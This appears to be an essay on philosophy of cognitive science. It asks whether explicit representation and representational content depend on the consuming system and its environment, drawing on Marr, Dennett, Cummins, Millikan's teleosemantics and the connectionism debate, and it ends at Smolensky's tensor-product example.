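# Whether Attributing a Representation Depends on the Processing System and Its Environment

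## What it means to say that a state represents something explicitly

A representation is a state that stands for something else, as a dot on a map stands for a town. Cognitive scientists explain much of what people, animals and computers do by the representations inside them, and they often distinguish explicit representations from those that are not explicit. Roughly, a state of a brain or a computer represents something explicitly when the system can use the information without first working it out. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether explicitness depends only on the state, or also on the system that uses it and that system's surroundings.

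Written numbers give a simple case. The vision scientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. By a formal system he meant only a set of symbols with rules for putting them together. His example was the number thirty-seven. The decimal numeral 37 splits it into powers of ten (3 × 10 + 7). The binary numeral 100101 splits it into powers of two (32 + 4 + 1). The Roman numeral XXXVII adds up tens, a five and ones. A reader who knows all three notations will find some questions easy in one of them and laborious in another:

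| Question | 37 | 100101 | XXXVII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a power of 10? | No: it is not a 1 followed by zeros | Takes working out | No: it is not a lone I, X, C or M |
| Is it a power of 2? | Takes working out | No: it has more than one 1 | Takes working out |
| Is it a multiple of 5? | No: it does not end in 0 or 5 | Takes working out | No: it contains an I |

According to Marr, any notation involves a trade-off because it makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. Notation also affects how easy it is to calculate. Adding and multiplying are both easy in decimal or binary, but in Roman numerals adding is hard and multiplying is even harder.

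All three numerals carry the same information, since anyone who knows the rules can convert one into another. They differ in how much work a particular user or machine must do to use that information. Marr described an engineer whose circuits suit binary arithmetic but whose customers want decimal numbers. The engineer can convert the numbers to binary, calculate, and convert the result back, or build less efficient circuits that calculate in decimal throughout. Marr reported that pocket calculators mostly took the second approach and general-purpose computers the first. The customer can use the digits 37 directly, but a binary circuit can add them only after conversion. This example suggests that whether information is explicit depends on the machine as well as the notation, although Marr wrote as if it depended on the notation alone.

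### Vehicle, content and consumer

The ink marks on a shop's price tag are a vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing. The content is what the marks represent, namely that the item costs thirty-seven dollars. The consumer is whatever takes the vehicle as input and acts on it, in this case the cashier or a scanner at the till. In a brain, the vehicle might be a pattern of firing neurons, and the consumer might be another group of neurons or the whole animal.

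Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, explains why a representation's vehicle and its content need separate names. The vehicle is the physical state, and a representation has its effects through it because only the physical state can cause anything. The content is the condition that must hold for the representation to be accurate. If an item costs seventy-three dollars and its price tag shows a different amount, the tag misrepresents the price, since it still has its content but that content is false.

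Many philosophers treat the possibility of error as a test of whether something represents at all. Fred Dretske's account of representation, which Elena Spitzer (2016) relies on in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains why. Fire reliably causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire, but smoke does not represent fire. On Dretske's account, a representation must also have the function of carrying its information, and it can get that function from natural selection, learning or design. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is in error because it was designed to indicate the fuel level, whereas smoke from a fog machine is not an error about fire because smoke has no function of indicating fire.

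### Explicit, implicit and tacit

In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that cognitive science had paid too much attention to explicit representation, and he distinguished two other kinds. His definition of explicit representation, quoted in Jake Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000), requires a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, "in the functionally relevant place in the system". The object must have an interpretation, and the system must have a mechanism for reading it. A price list in a locked drawer has structure and meaning, but it is not an explicit representation for a till that cannot read it. Explicitness, on this definition, therefore depends on the system as well as the symbol. The definition does not limit how long the reading may take, a gap that David Kirsh tried to close in 1990 by defining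 explicitness in terms of the work a system must do.

For Dennett, a system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly. In Spitzer's example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up. Taken literally, this definition is so broad that anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would implicitly represent every theorem that follows from them, including theorems no one will ever prove.

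Chandler doubts that implications of this kind explain anything until somebody can draw them. Dennett imagined four people with different information about a murder in Trafalgar Square. Each person's information implies the same proposition, and all four give the same answer when asked whether it is true. Chandler replies that they answer alike because each of them can work the answer out. This seems right, and it suggests a narrower and more useful notion of implicit information as information that a system can derive from what it explicitly represents but has not yet derived.

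Dennett's example of tacit representation was a pocket calculator, which returns 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up any rule of arithmetic. Its engineers arranged the circuits so that the outputs conform to arithmetic. It holds no explicit representations apart from the question, the answer and some interim results. Spitzer contrasts it with a calculator that works from a stored table of sums. The table's entries would be explicit representations, because the machine looks them up. The two calculators could give identical answers to every question, so no one could tell them apart by their answers alone.

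Dennett admitted that he had given "tacit" only an "impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he had pointed at examples. Whether tacit representation counts as representation is still an open question. Spitzer thinks it does, on Dretske's terms, because the circuits carry information about how to add and by design have the function of carrying it. The obvious objection is that this account is too broad. Planets move in conformity with Kepler's laws, and hardly anyone wants to say that planets represent those laws. Chandler suggests replying that a planet's motion serves no function, so there is no task whose success depends on the laws being true. The reply works, but it makes tacit representation depend on a system's purpose or history, which nobody can determine from the circuits alone.

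### The chess program that wanted its queen out

Dennett's best-known example of inexplicit information comes from the designer of a chess program, who complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was useful because an opponent who relied on it could usually expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

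Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, considered where a chess program might hold the information that it should bring its queen out early. Unlike Dretske, he allowed information to be false, which matters here because bringing the queen out early is usually bad chess. He set aside the text of the program and looked at what the machine constructs while it runs. A program might contain a general rule such as "in circumstance C, set the goal of deploying the highest rated piece". If C tends to arise early, the running machine builds the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN, and the representation is explicit even though the programmer never wrote it. Cummins found that case boring and asked what could be going on if the machine never builds such a goal.

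A program may carry information in the order in which it does things. Cummins describes a program for finding faults in circuits that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, though no symbol in memory has that content. Now imagine a chess program that considers its lowest rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move among them. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which suits the later stages of a game. Early on, few moves by the lesser pieces score well, so the program turns to the queen too soon. In neither case does any further process use the program's place in its list of instructions as a premise for conclusions about power supplies or queens. This answers the objection that such a place is a physical state too, and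 so a perfectly good vehicle.

The information may also lie partly outside the machine. Cummins imagines writing directions from your house to his that use only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. If you follow them on the right streets, you arrive at his door, but you could not work out where he lives from the directions alone. If you had a second set of directions to the house of a man called Paul, you could not even tell whether the two men live in the same place. You would need the streets themselves or a detailed map to work out either.

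A chess program's opponents could have the same role as the streets. Suppose the program's tactics for controlling the centre are weak, and good opponents regularly exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins argues that in this case neither the machine nor its programmer thinks that the queen should come out early, and that if anyone has that goal, it is the opponent.

In his last case, the program contains the line IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN. Cummins denies that this machine believes it should deploy its queen early, although the case looks like the easiest one for the designer's complaint. The machine executes the rule, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. It does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds a record of them that can serve as a premise in its reasoning and, if the program learns, be checked against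 evidence. The rule cannot be used in either way. A file on the disk may well contain the rule in plain symbols, but it is read by the interpreter, the separate software that carries out the program's instructions. So the file is a representation for the interpreter and not for the chess player. If an engineer built the same rule into the wiring, the machine would play the same way without the file.

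This is probably the clearest early case of the same string of symbols being an explicit representation for one system but not for another. The case depends on treating the interpreter and the chess player as two systems, although they share one computer. Someone who counts systems by their hardware could reply that the computer as a whole represents the rule. Anyone who holds that representation is relative to a consumer therefore needs to explain where one consumer ends and the next begins.

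Chandler instead reads the example as a tacit desire. On this reading, the program wants its queen out because getting it out is the function of what the program does. This fits the program with the direct instruction but fits the others badly, since nobody designed them to bring the queen out and their habit of doing so is an accident.

### Explicit does not mean conscious

In everyday speech, explicit knowledge is knowledge that a person can put into words. Psychologists often use the term similarly, which causes confusion because a state can be explicit in Dennett's sense without anyone being aware of it.

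Experiments on artificial grammars show the difference between implicit and explicit knowledge. Participants memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules about which letter may come after which. The experimenter then tells them that there are rules, without saying what they are, and asks them to judge whether new strings follow the rules. In Arthur Reber's first study, from 1967, people judged 69% of new strings correctly where chance was 50%, as Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner (1998) report in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* cites a later result in which people who said they were guessing still got 65% right, though that figure comes from only about ten people. In a 2020 study, *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior*, participants were told to look for the rules, and most still could not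 report everything they had learned. They were more aware of the simpler grammar than of the harder one.

So people can know things that they cannot state. The scores do not show what form this knowledge takes, because explicit or tacit knowledge could produce a score of 69%. The knowledge would be represented explicitly if a participant's brain stored a rule such as "M can be followed by T", which some process read each time a string appeared but which the processes behind speech could not access. It would be tacit if it were spread over the strengths of many connections, with no separate vehicle for any one rule.

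In *Mental Explicitness*, Pierre Steiner (2005) concludes that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for explicit representation. For instance, most of the information that the visual system processes never becomes conscious. He expresses this by distinguishing representations in the system from representations for the system, where "the system" is the whole person. Cummins uses "to" and "for" more narrowly, to refer to whichever process reads the representation. A late stage of vision can use an earlier stage's output while the person knows nothing about either.

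### Whether, what and how

Dienes and Perner say that a system explicitly represents a fact if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate that fact. Steiner objects that this definition is too loose, because the connection strengths in a neural network also have the function of indicating relations in the world and so might count as explicit. If every state with such a function is explicit, then representing something explicitly is the same as representing it, and it is unclear what "implicit" could mean.

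The objection works because the definition conflates three questions: whether a state represents anything, what it represents, and whether it represents that explicitly. The answer to each may depend on the consumer, the environment, both or neither.

Cracks in a pavement that happen to form the shape 37 represent nothing. One explanation is that nobody uses them as a numeral. Another is that they have the wrong history, since nobody made them for that purpose. Someone who thinks structure alone is enough for representation would have to find some flaw in the cracks themselves.

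What a state represents can vary in similar ways. The string 101 stands for one hundred and one to a reader of decimal and for five to a reader of binary. Cummins's directions lead to a different house if the person following them starts from a different street or counts driveways as intersections.

Steiner quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a symbol represents information explicitly by its intrinsic properties. On this view, explicitness doesn't depend on the reader or the surroundings. The view underlies the classical side of the later dispute over whether neural networks contain structured representations. The engineer's binary circuit is evidence against it.

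Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone can hold that causes or conventions determine what a state represents, regardless of who uses it, and still think that how explicitly the state represents it depends on the user. The numeral 37 represents thirty-seven for both the customer and the engineer's machine, but only the machine has to convert it before adding.

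## From 1984: theories in which the consumer of a state fixes what it means

Ruth Millikan argued that the consumer of a state determines what the state represents, not only how easy its information is to use. She set out the theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and more briefly in "Biosemantics" (1989). Her theory is the most influential version of teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain the content of representations in terms of biological functions.

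Any such theory has to explain how a state can be in error. The obvious alternative, that a state represents whatever causes it, fails to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Cats usually cause the state she is in, but this time a fox did. If the state represents whatever causes it, it must mean "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. The same would be true of anything else she misidentified. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

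### Producers, consumers and functions

Millikan's solution relies on a historical notion of function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its proper function because it helped the owners of earlier hearts survive and reproduce, which is part of why hearts exist today. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) added that things can also derive functions from the devices that produce them, so a state can have a function even if no state quite like it has occurred before.

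On her account, a representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Natural selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into the trees. This is a good response to a leopard but a bad one to an eagle, so the call means that there is a leopard. The listeners' behaviour determines this meaning, and the sound could have been quite different.

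To find out what a state represents, one works backwards from its consumer:

1. Identify the consumer and its proper function.
2. Consider the past occasions on which consumers of that kind performed the function and so helped their kind to survive.
3. Ask what the state had to correspond to on those occasions, in order to explain the consumer's success.

The answer to the third step is the content. Millikan calls it a Normal condition, capitalized because it need not be usual. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) explains that a condition is Normal if conditions of the same type held when the system's ancestors succeeded and help to explain why they did. Most sperm never meet an egg, but the presence of an egg is still a Normal condition for a sperm to do its job. Similarly, an alarm call could mean "leopard" even if most such calls were false alarms, as long as the true ones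 saved enough monkeys.

Millikan also requires that a representation belong to a system of related ones. A honey bee that has found nectar performs a waggle dance, and other bees then fly in a direction and over a distance that depend on the direction and length of its waggle run. A change in the dance corresponds to a change in the place. Structure alone doesn't fix the content, because anyone can pair a set of dances with any equally large set of places in many ways. One pairing matters because bees that flew in accordance with it found nectar.

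### Fly, food or dark speck

A frog shoots out its tongue at almost any small, dark, moving thing that comes close enough. The thing is usually an insect, which the frog eats. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the state in the frog's visual system represents when this happens.

The producer is the visual system. The consumer is the prey-catching system, the motor mechanisms that aim and release the tongue, and its proper function is to provide the frog with food. When ancestral frogs fed themselves this way, the state corresponded to food within reach. So on Millikan's theory it means that there is frog food at that place and time. It doesn't mean that there is a fly or a dark speck, because neither would have helped the frog's ancestors unless it contained nutrients. If an experimenter dangles a plastic pellet and the frog snaps at it, the frog's state is false.

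The frog's present surroundings don't affect what its state means. If someone raised a frog in a tank where every small moving thing was an inedible pellet, its state would still mean food, and it would be false every time. Cummins's written directions lead to different houses depending on the street where someone starts. Millikan's theory also makes meaning depend on an environment, but the relevant one is where the consumer's ancestors used such states successfully.

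Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, points out that Millikan first gave the content of the frog's state as an edible bug and later as frog food, which fits her theory better because bugs matter to the frog only as nutrition. (Millikan was still writing about the case in 2023, in "Teleosemantics and the Frogs".) But if the content depends on what benefits the frog, it is hard to see why it should stop at food. An infected fly does a frog no good, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food with no crow about". By the same reasoning, the vervets' call would mean a hungry leopard, since a leopard that has just eaten is little danger to them.

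Millikan replied that the state could have such specific content only if the producer were sensitive to signs of infection or of crows, and the frog's visual system is not. Withrington thinks this reply fails if being sensitive to something just means being correlated with it. On the occasions that mattered for selection, the frog's state was correlated with uninfected flies. Another problem is that the reply makes content depend partly on what the producer can detect, so the consumer no longer fixes content alone.

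Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to make a related objection. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at something red. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf. Yet a kimu would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf, and it might not recognise a snorf right in front of it.

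Millikan accepted the result. She argued that a state can represent properties that don't cause it. Otherwise a tortoise could never see anything as food, because nutritional value has no effect on its eyes. This is a fair point, but her theory still implies that a kimu represents the absence of an animal it has no means of detecting.

### Fixing content by what causes the state

Dretske's account puts more weight on the producer. It holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In Dretske's sense, a state indicates a condition only if, given certain background conditions, the state never occurs without that condition. Indication therefore cannot be wrong, and error arises only when a state fails to perform its function, as with the stuck fuel gauge.

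Dretske saw a problem with this in certain ocean bacteria. Oxygen is bad for them, and they carry tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free sediment. Someone who holds a bar magnet near them can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The bacteria's magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but they are working perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions of the function seem acceptable.

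Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer causes could be what the state indicates. This requirement would leave the content undecided for a frog whose snapping is innate. It would also deny definite content to any innate perceptual system, which seems too strong, and he later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

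Karen Neander developed a more precise theory of this kind, most fully in a 2017 book. She argued that visual systems have the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and that each state represents whatever it is supposed to be a response to. But a system that responds to an insect also responds to the light coming off it. Neander therefore added the condition that the state represents the insect if the system evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the insect, and not the other way round.

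On her theory the frog represents something small, dark and moving, because its visual system cannot detect nutrition and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore making no mistake. Frogs can still misrepresent things, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. The theory also implies that the kimu represent red, which is the natural answer. Its main limitation is that it covers only perception and not, for example, thoughts about tomorrow, which, as Millikan and others have pointed out, tomorrow does not cause.

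Schulte (2012), in *How Frogs See the World*, objected to settling such questions by intuition and proposed testing the theories empirically. He and Neander both argued that Millikan's theory fits badly with the science of vision. Standard accounts hold that the visual system represents surface features first and the properties that matter for survival only afterwards, but on Millikan's theory the frog seems to represent food without first representing surface features.

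Withrington interprets the experiments of Jörg-Peter Ewert and David Ingle differently from Neander and Schulte, who also rely on them. Ewert and Ingle described toads and frogs as recognising prey by its smallness and movement. Withrington therefore requires a state's content to be something that both normally causes the state and makes the consumer's behaviour beneficial. Marmosets, for example, give a particular call when they see insects but not when they see fruit. Insects matter to them as a source of protein, but they cannot recognise protein as such. The biologists who studied the call took it to mean insects, and Withrington's theory gives the same result.

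There are other proposals. Nicholas Agar puts all the relevant properties into the content, and Manolo Martínez argues for the natural kind that explains why those properties go together, which in this case is roughly the fly. The proposals disagree about which of the frog's snaps are mistakes:

| What the frog's state means | Defended by | Snap at a plastic pellet | Snap at a bit of dangled meat |
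|---|---|---|---|
| There is food | Millikan | Mistake | Correct |
| There is something small, dark and moving | Neander | Correct | Correct |
| There is small, dark, moving food | Agar | Mistake | Correct |
| There is a fly | Martínez | Mistake | Mistake |
| There is a prey animal | Withrington | Mistake | Mistake |

The frog snaps in every case, so its snaps alone cannot show who is right. Bergman suggests that the theory need not choose. A state might have several candidate contents, and a theory that fails to pick one would then describe the facts correctly. The candidates are still limited, since nothing in the frog's history would make its state mean that it is raining. This view seems sensible for frogs but would be harder to accept for people, who can think about flies without thinking about food.

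### Adding information to the theory

Nicholas Shea raised a different objection in *Consumers need information* (2007). We often explain success by true representation, as when we say that the frog caught something because its state was true. But if the state's content is defined as the condition under which snapping succeeds, this means only that the frog succeeded because the conditions for success held. Shea proposed an input condition, which requires a simple representation to also carry information about what it represents. Truth can then help explain success, because the state's link with food is no longer defined only by what happens after the frog snaps.

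The objection has some force, but "there was food in front of it" is a good explanation of why a frog got fed on any theory of content. The input condition also makes little difference in the frog's case. Food is more likely to be present when the state occurs than when it does not, so the state carries information about food and can still mean food.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea started from what a whole system achieves. He argued that a representational system produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes barely meets this condition, and one that responds only to temperature does not. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome. The system must produce that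 outcome using internal states whose relations to the world it can exploit. These relations may be correlations, like that between the frog's state and its prey, or structural correspondences, like that between a map and a town.

According to Withrington, Shea still counts nutritiousness among the properties that the frog represents, which puts him closer to Millikan than to Neander. But he does not require a separate producer and consumer. This is an advantage when applying the theory to brains, where most areas send signals back and forth and there may be no point at which production stops and consumption begins. Some critics reply that his conditions are now too easy to meet.

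### The consumer of a neuron's signal

Neuroscientists commonly describe a single neuron as representing a small piece of the world, such as an edge at one place in the visual field. Rosa Cao (2012) asked what the consumer of such a signal could be. She proposed that a receiver of meaningful signals must be competent, meaning it can use the signals to obtain rewards from its environment, and must have some flexibility in how it responds to them.

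Hutto and Myin quote Cao's conclusions at length in *Evolving Enactivism*. Cao considered several possible receivers, including the cells on either side of a synapse and whole assemblies of neurons. The cell that receives a signal across a synapse is a plausible consumer, but it deals only with chemicals and other cells. If the signal means anything to such a receiver, Cao argued, it means something like "I'm active!" She compared the single neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, who produces sensible answers in Chinese by following rules without understanding a word. The neuron's activity may be well correlated with something outside the animal, but only the whole organism can use that correlation to look for food or avoid a predator.

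In these theories, the content of a burst of spikes in the frog's visual system depends on which consumer is considered. If the consumer is the next cell, the burst means at most that the sending cell is active. If the consumer is the whole frog, the burst is a small part of what it uses to feed itself, and so helps to represent food. The spikes are the same, but the two consumers use them for different jobs, which need different conditions to succeed.

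The same difficulty arose with Cummins's chess program, where the interpreter could read a rule that the chess player could not. Cao's requirements let us distinguish consumers by what they can do instead of by where they are. Some cases remain intermediate, such as the frog's prey-catching system, which is larger than a cell and smaller than a frog. It certainly obtains rewards, but whether it is flexible enough is a matter of degree. Cao allowed that brain areas might handle meaningful information of some minimal kind.

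Hutto and Myin go further and deny that anything in the brain has content. In their view, neural activity covaries with features of the world and influences what the organism does, and this is enough to explain the brain's contribution. Cao's argument alone doesn't support their conclusion, because it depends on how little a single cell can do. Eric Thomson, commenting on their essay, objected that physiologists routinely measure the information in sensory systems, and that states with the function of covarying with the world help to explain behaviour. He saw no benefit in ceasing to call such states "representations".

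### A creature with no history

Millikan's theory makes content depend on the past, and Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987) is the standard objection to such theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson that walks and talks just as he does. On Millikan's theory, its brain states represent nothing, because it has no ancestors and so its parts have no proper functions. Most people find it very hard to believe that such a creature would have no thoughts or perceptions.

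Millikan and Neander have replied that our intuitions about Swampman are wrong. Someone in 1700 could have imagined water that wasn't H₂O, but such a thing is impossible, because water is H₂O. Representation may likewise turn out to have a historical nature that nobody can discover by imagining cases. Papineau grants that Swampman might have thoughts but says this is irrelevant, because teleosemantics is about what representation is in the actual world. Schulte objects that a theory cannot reduce representation to selection and also admit that there could be representation without selection.

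Shea's response is less extreme. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports that he accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but thinks it would acquire some by interacting with its surroundings and learning from the results. Learning matters for ordinary creatures too. *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* (Garson and Papineau) describes attempts to explain how people can represent things that did not exist when their brains evolved, by counting conditioning and the selection of neural connections as selection processes. A further question is whether training gives an artificial network functions in the same way.

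A consumer theory can also define functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, and Gualtiero Piccinini ties functions to regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival. On Nanay's definition, Swampman's eyes would have a function from the moment it appeared. Critics have attacked this notion of function heavily, but it shows that the Swampman objection applies to the requirement of a history, not to the requirement of a consumer. Swampman has no past, but it does have consumers, because its visual states guide its hands and feet exactly as Davidson's guide his.

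### Information that nothing uses

A brain state might also carry information that no other part of the brain uses. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four questions about an internal state: whether it carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether anything actually uses it. In their example, the brain of a rat looking for food in a maze might carry information about the texture of the walls in an easily read format, although the texture doesn't help the rat find the food. A state could even carry useful information in a usable format and still not affect what the rat does.

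On Millikan's theory, a state represents nothing if no consumer has the function of using it, even if a scientist with an electrode could learn a great deal from it. Many researchers would still call such a state a representation. On the broadest usage that Baker and colleagues describe, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

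The main argument for the stricter view is again that information alone does not allow for error. Baker and colleagues compare two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. The wearer reaches to the left for things on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But the wearer's visual states carry just as much information about the scene as the other person's, so a purely informational notion of representation gives no reason to call either person's states wrong.

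On Millikan's theory, a state whose consumer has stopped working differs from a state that has no consumer. If injury cuts off a frog's prey-catching system from its eyes, that system still has the function of responding to the visual state, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. The visual state should therefore still mean food, even if the frog never snaps again. A state that no system has evolved or learned to use would mean nothing. An anatomist who looked only at the present wiring might find both states unused, so a complete description of a brain today would not always be enough to determine what it represents.

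Theories in which a state's causes fix its content also rely on how the state is used. Selection could favour the frog's response to small dark things only because that response affected what ancestral frogs did next. Neander therefore needs consumers to explain why the visual system has its function, although in her theory they do not determine what the frog's state represents.

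## 1988 to 1991: whether neural networks contain structured representations

The state that makes a frog snap may have no parts that mean anything on their own. The thought that John loves Mary seems different, because it involves John, Mary and a relation between them. In the late 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists began to argue about whether the mental state behind such a thought must have parts, as the sentence "John loves Mary" does. Some held that a state contains a part only if the part is physically there. Others thought it was enough for some process to be able to recover the part or respond to it, which would make a state's structure depend partly on what a system can do with it.

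The argument began with the success of connectionism, which models the mind with artificial neural networks. These networks consist of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights, which change during training. Each unit adds up its incoming activity and sends out a signal that depends on the total. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a mind cannot be a machine of this kind, at least at the level that psychology studies. They defended the older "classical" view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a conventional computer.

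### The argument from systematicity

Their main argument has three premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Constituent structure explains why. The representations behind the two thoughts have the same parts, so a mind that can build one can build the other.
3. A network's representations either lack constituent structure or have it only because the network implements a classical system.

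If all three are true, connectionists face a dilemma that *Systematicity redux* later set out. A network without structured representations cannot explain why thought is systematic, while a network that implements a classical system can explain it but is not an alternative to the classical theory. Similarly, a computer's transistors are not an alternative to the program that runs on them.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed the same holds for thoughts, even in animals without language. They thought it would be very odd if an animal could learn to choose a picture of a square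 larger than a triangle, but never one of a triangle larger than a square. They admitted that this was an empirical question and said they were prepared to bet on the answer.

Inference is systematic too. Anyone who can infer from "John and Mary went shopping" that John went shopping can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went shopping." Nothing about neural networks in general rules out a mind that can make the first inference but not the second, or one that can make such inferences only from premises it learned on a particular day.

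Some philosophers have denied that systematicity needs a psychological explanation. On a view associated with Gareth Evans, a creature that could not think that Mary loves John would not count as thinking that John loves Mary. Systematicity would then follow from what we mean by "thought". Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, replies that we would still need to know why people have so many thoughts and no "pseudothoughts", his term for states that are just like thoughts except that they lack these connections to other thoughts.

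Evolution might explain systematicity in a very simple creature. Lormand imagines an insect that can think only that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. Natural selection could have produced a separate unit for each of these four thoughts. But people have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person, so selection could hardly have produced a separate unit for each one. This seems right, so the argument depends mainly on the other two premises.

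### What counts as a part

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained what they meant by structure with two simple machines, both of which infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. It uses the same operation to infer A from A&B and to infer (A or B or C) from (A or B or C)&(D or E or F). The other machine is a network in which a unit labelled "A&B" excites a unit labelled "A".

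On the tape, the symbol A is literally part of the symbol A&B, whereas no part of the network's "A&B" unit means A. The unit's label has parts, but the label is only for the researcher, and the network would work the same way if someone swapped all the labels.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also required a classical system to respond to the structure of its symbols. The parts of a symbol had to correspond to something physical in the brain, and these physical parts and their arrangement had to cause what the system does. Fodor and Pylyshyn took structure to be a physical property of the state, but a machine whose symbols had this structure would not be classical if its operations ignored it.

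They denied that networks could get constituents by using distributed representations, in which a pattern over many units does the representing. The parts of a pattern are constituents only if they represent something themselves. Even if they do, the pattern may not show which parts belong together. Suppose a network represents that John loves Mary by activating three units, one for John as the agent, one for loving and one for Mary as the object. If it also represents that Bill hates Sally with three more units, the same six units are active as would be if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary.

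More specific units, such as one for being a hater of Sally, would remove the ambiguity, but the network would then need roughly as many units as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cited an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

In *Connectionism and compositionality*, David Chalmers (1993) argues that this part of the argument proves too much. A network can implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at least if the machine's tape is finite. Everyone, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, agrees that such a network has structured representations. But their case against networks makes no exception for it, so if the case were sound, that network would have no structured representations either.

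A defender could restate the argument so that it applies to any system without classical constituents, network or not. Chalmers objects that this assumes what Fodor and Pylyshyn needed to prove. He traces their mistake to assuming that each concept has its own fixed units. Lormand, who otherwise sides with them, also says they give almost no argument for extending their conclusion from single units to patterns. If the pattern for John can change with his role, one set of units can represent both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John, with a different pattern for each.

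### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, at first argued that a network's constituents vary with their context. If we take the pattern for a can with coffee and remove what it shares with the pattern for a can without coffee, the remainder represents coffee. Starting with a man with coffee or a tree with coffee would give a different remainder. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that such variation would make ordinary reasoning unreliable. For example, we infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the premises that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion need not follow if "slower than" stands for a slightly different relation in each premise.

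In 1990 Smolensky published a method that assigns a fixed vector, or list of numbers, to each word (the filler) and another vector to the word's role in the sentence. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers called a tensor product. We then add the grids for all the bindings in the sentence.

For example, suppose John is (2, 1), Mary is (1, 3), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of beloved is (1, −1). This leaves out the verb, which would need a third role and therefore longer role vectors. For John as lover, the top row of the grid is John's first number, 2, times each number in the role, and the bottom row is his second number, 1, times the same numbers.

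| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Mary as beloved | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| Sum: John loves Mary | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
| Sum: Mary loves John | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

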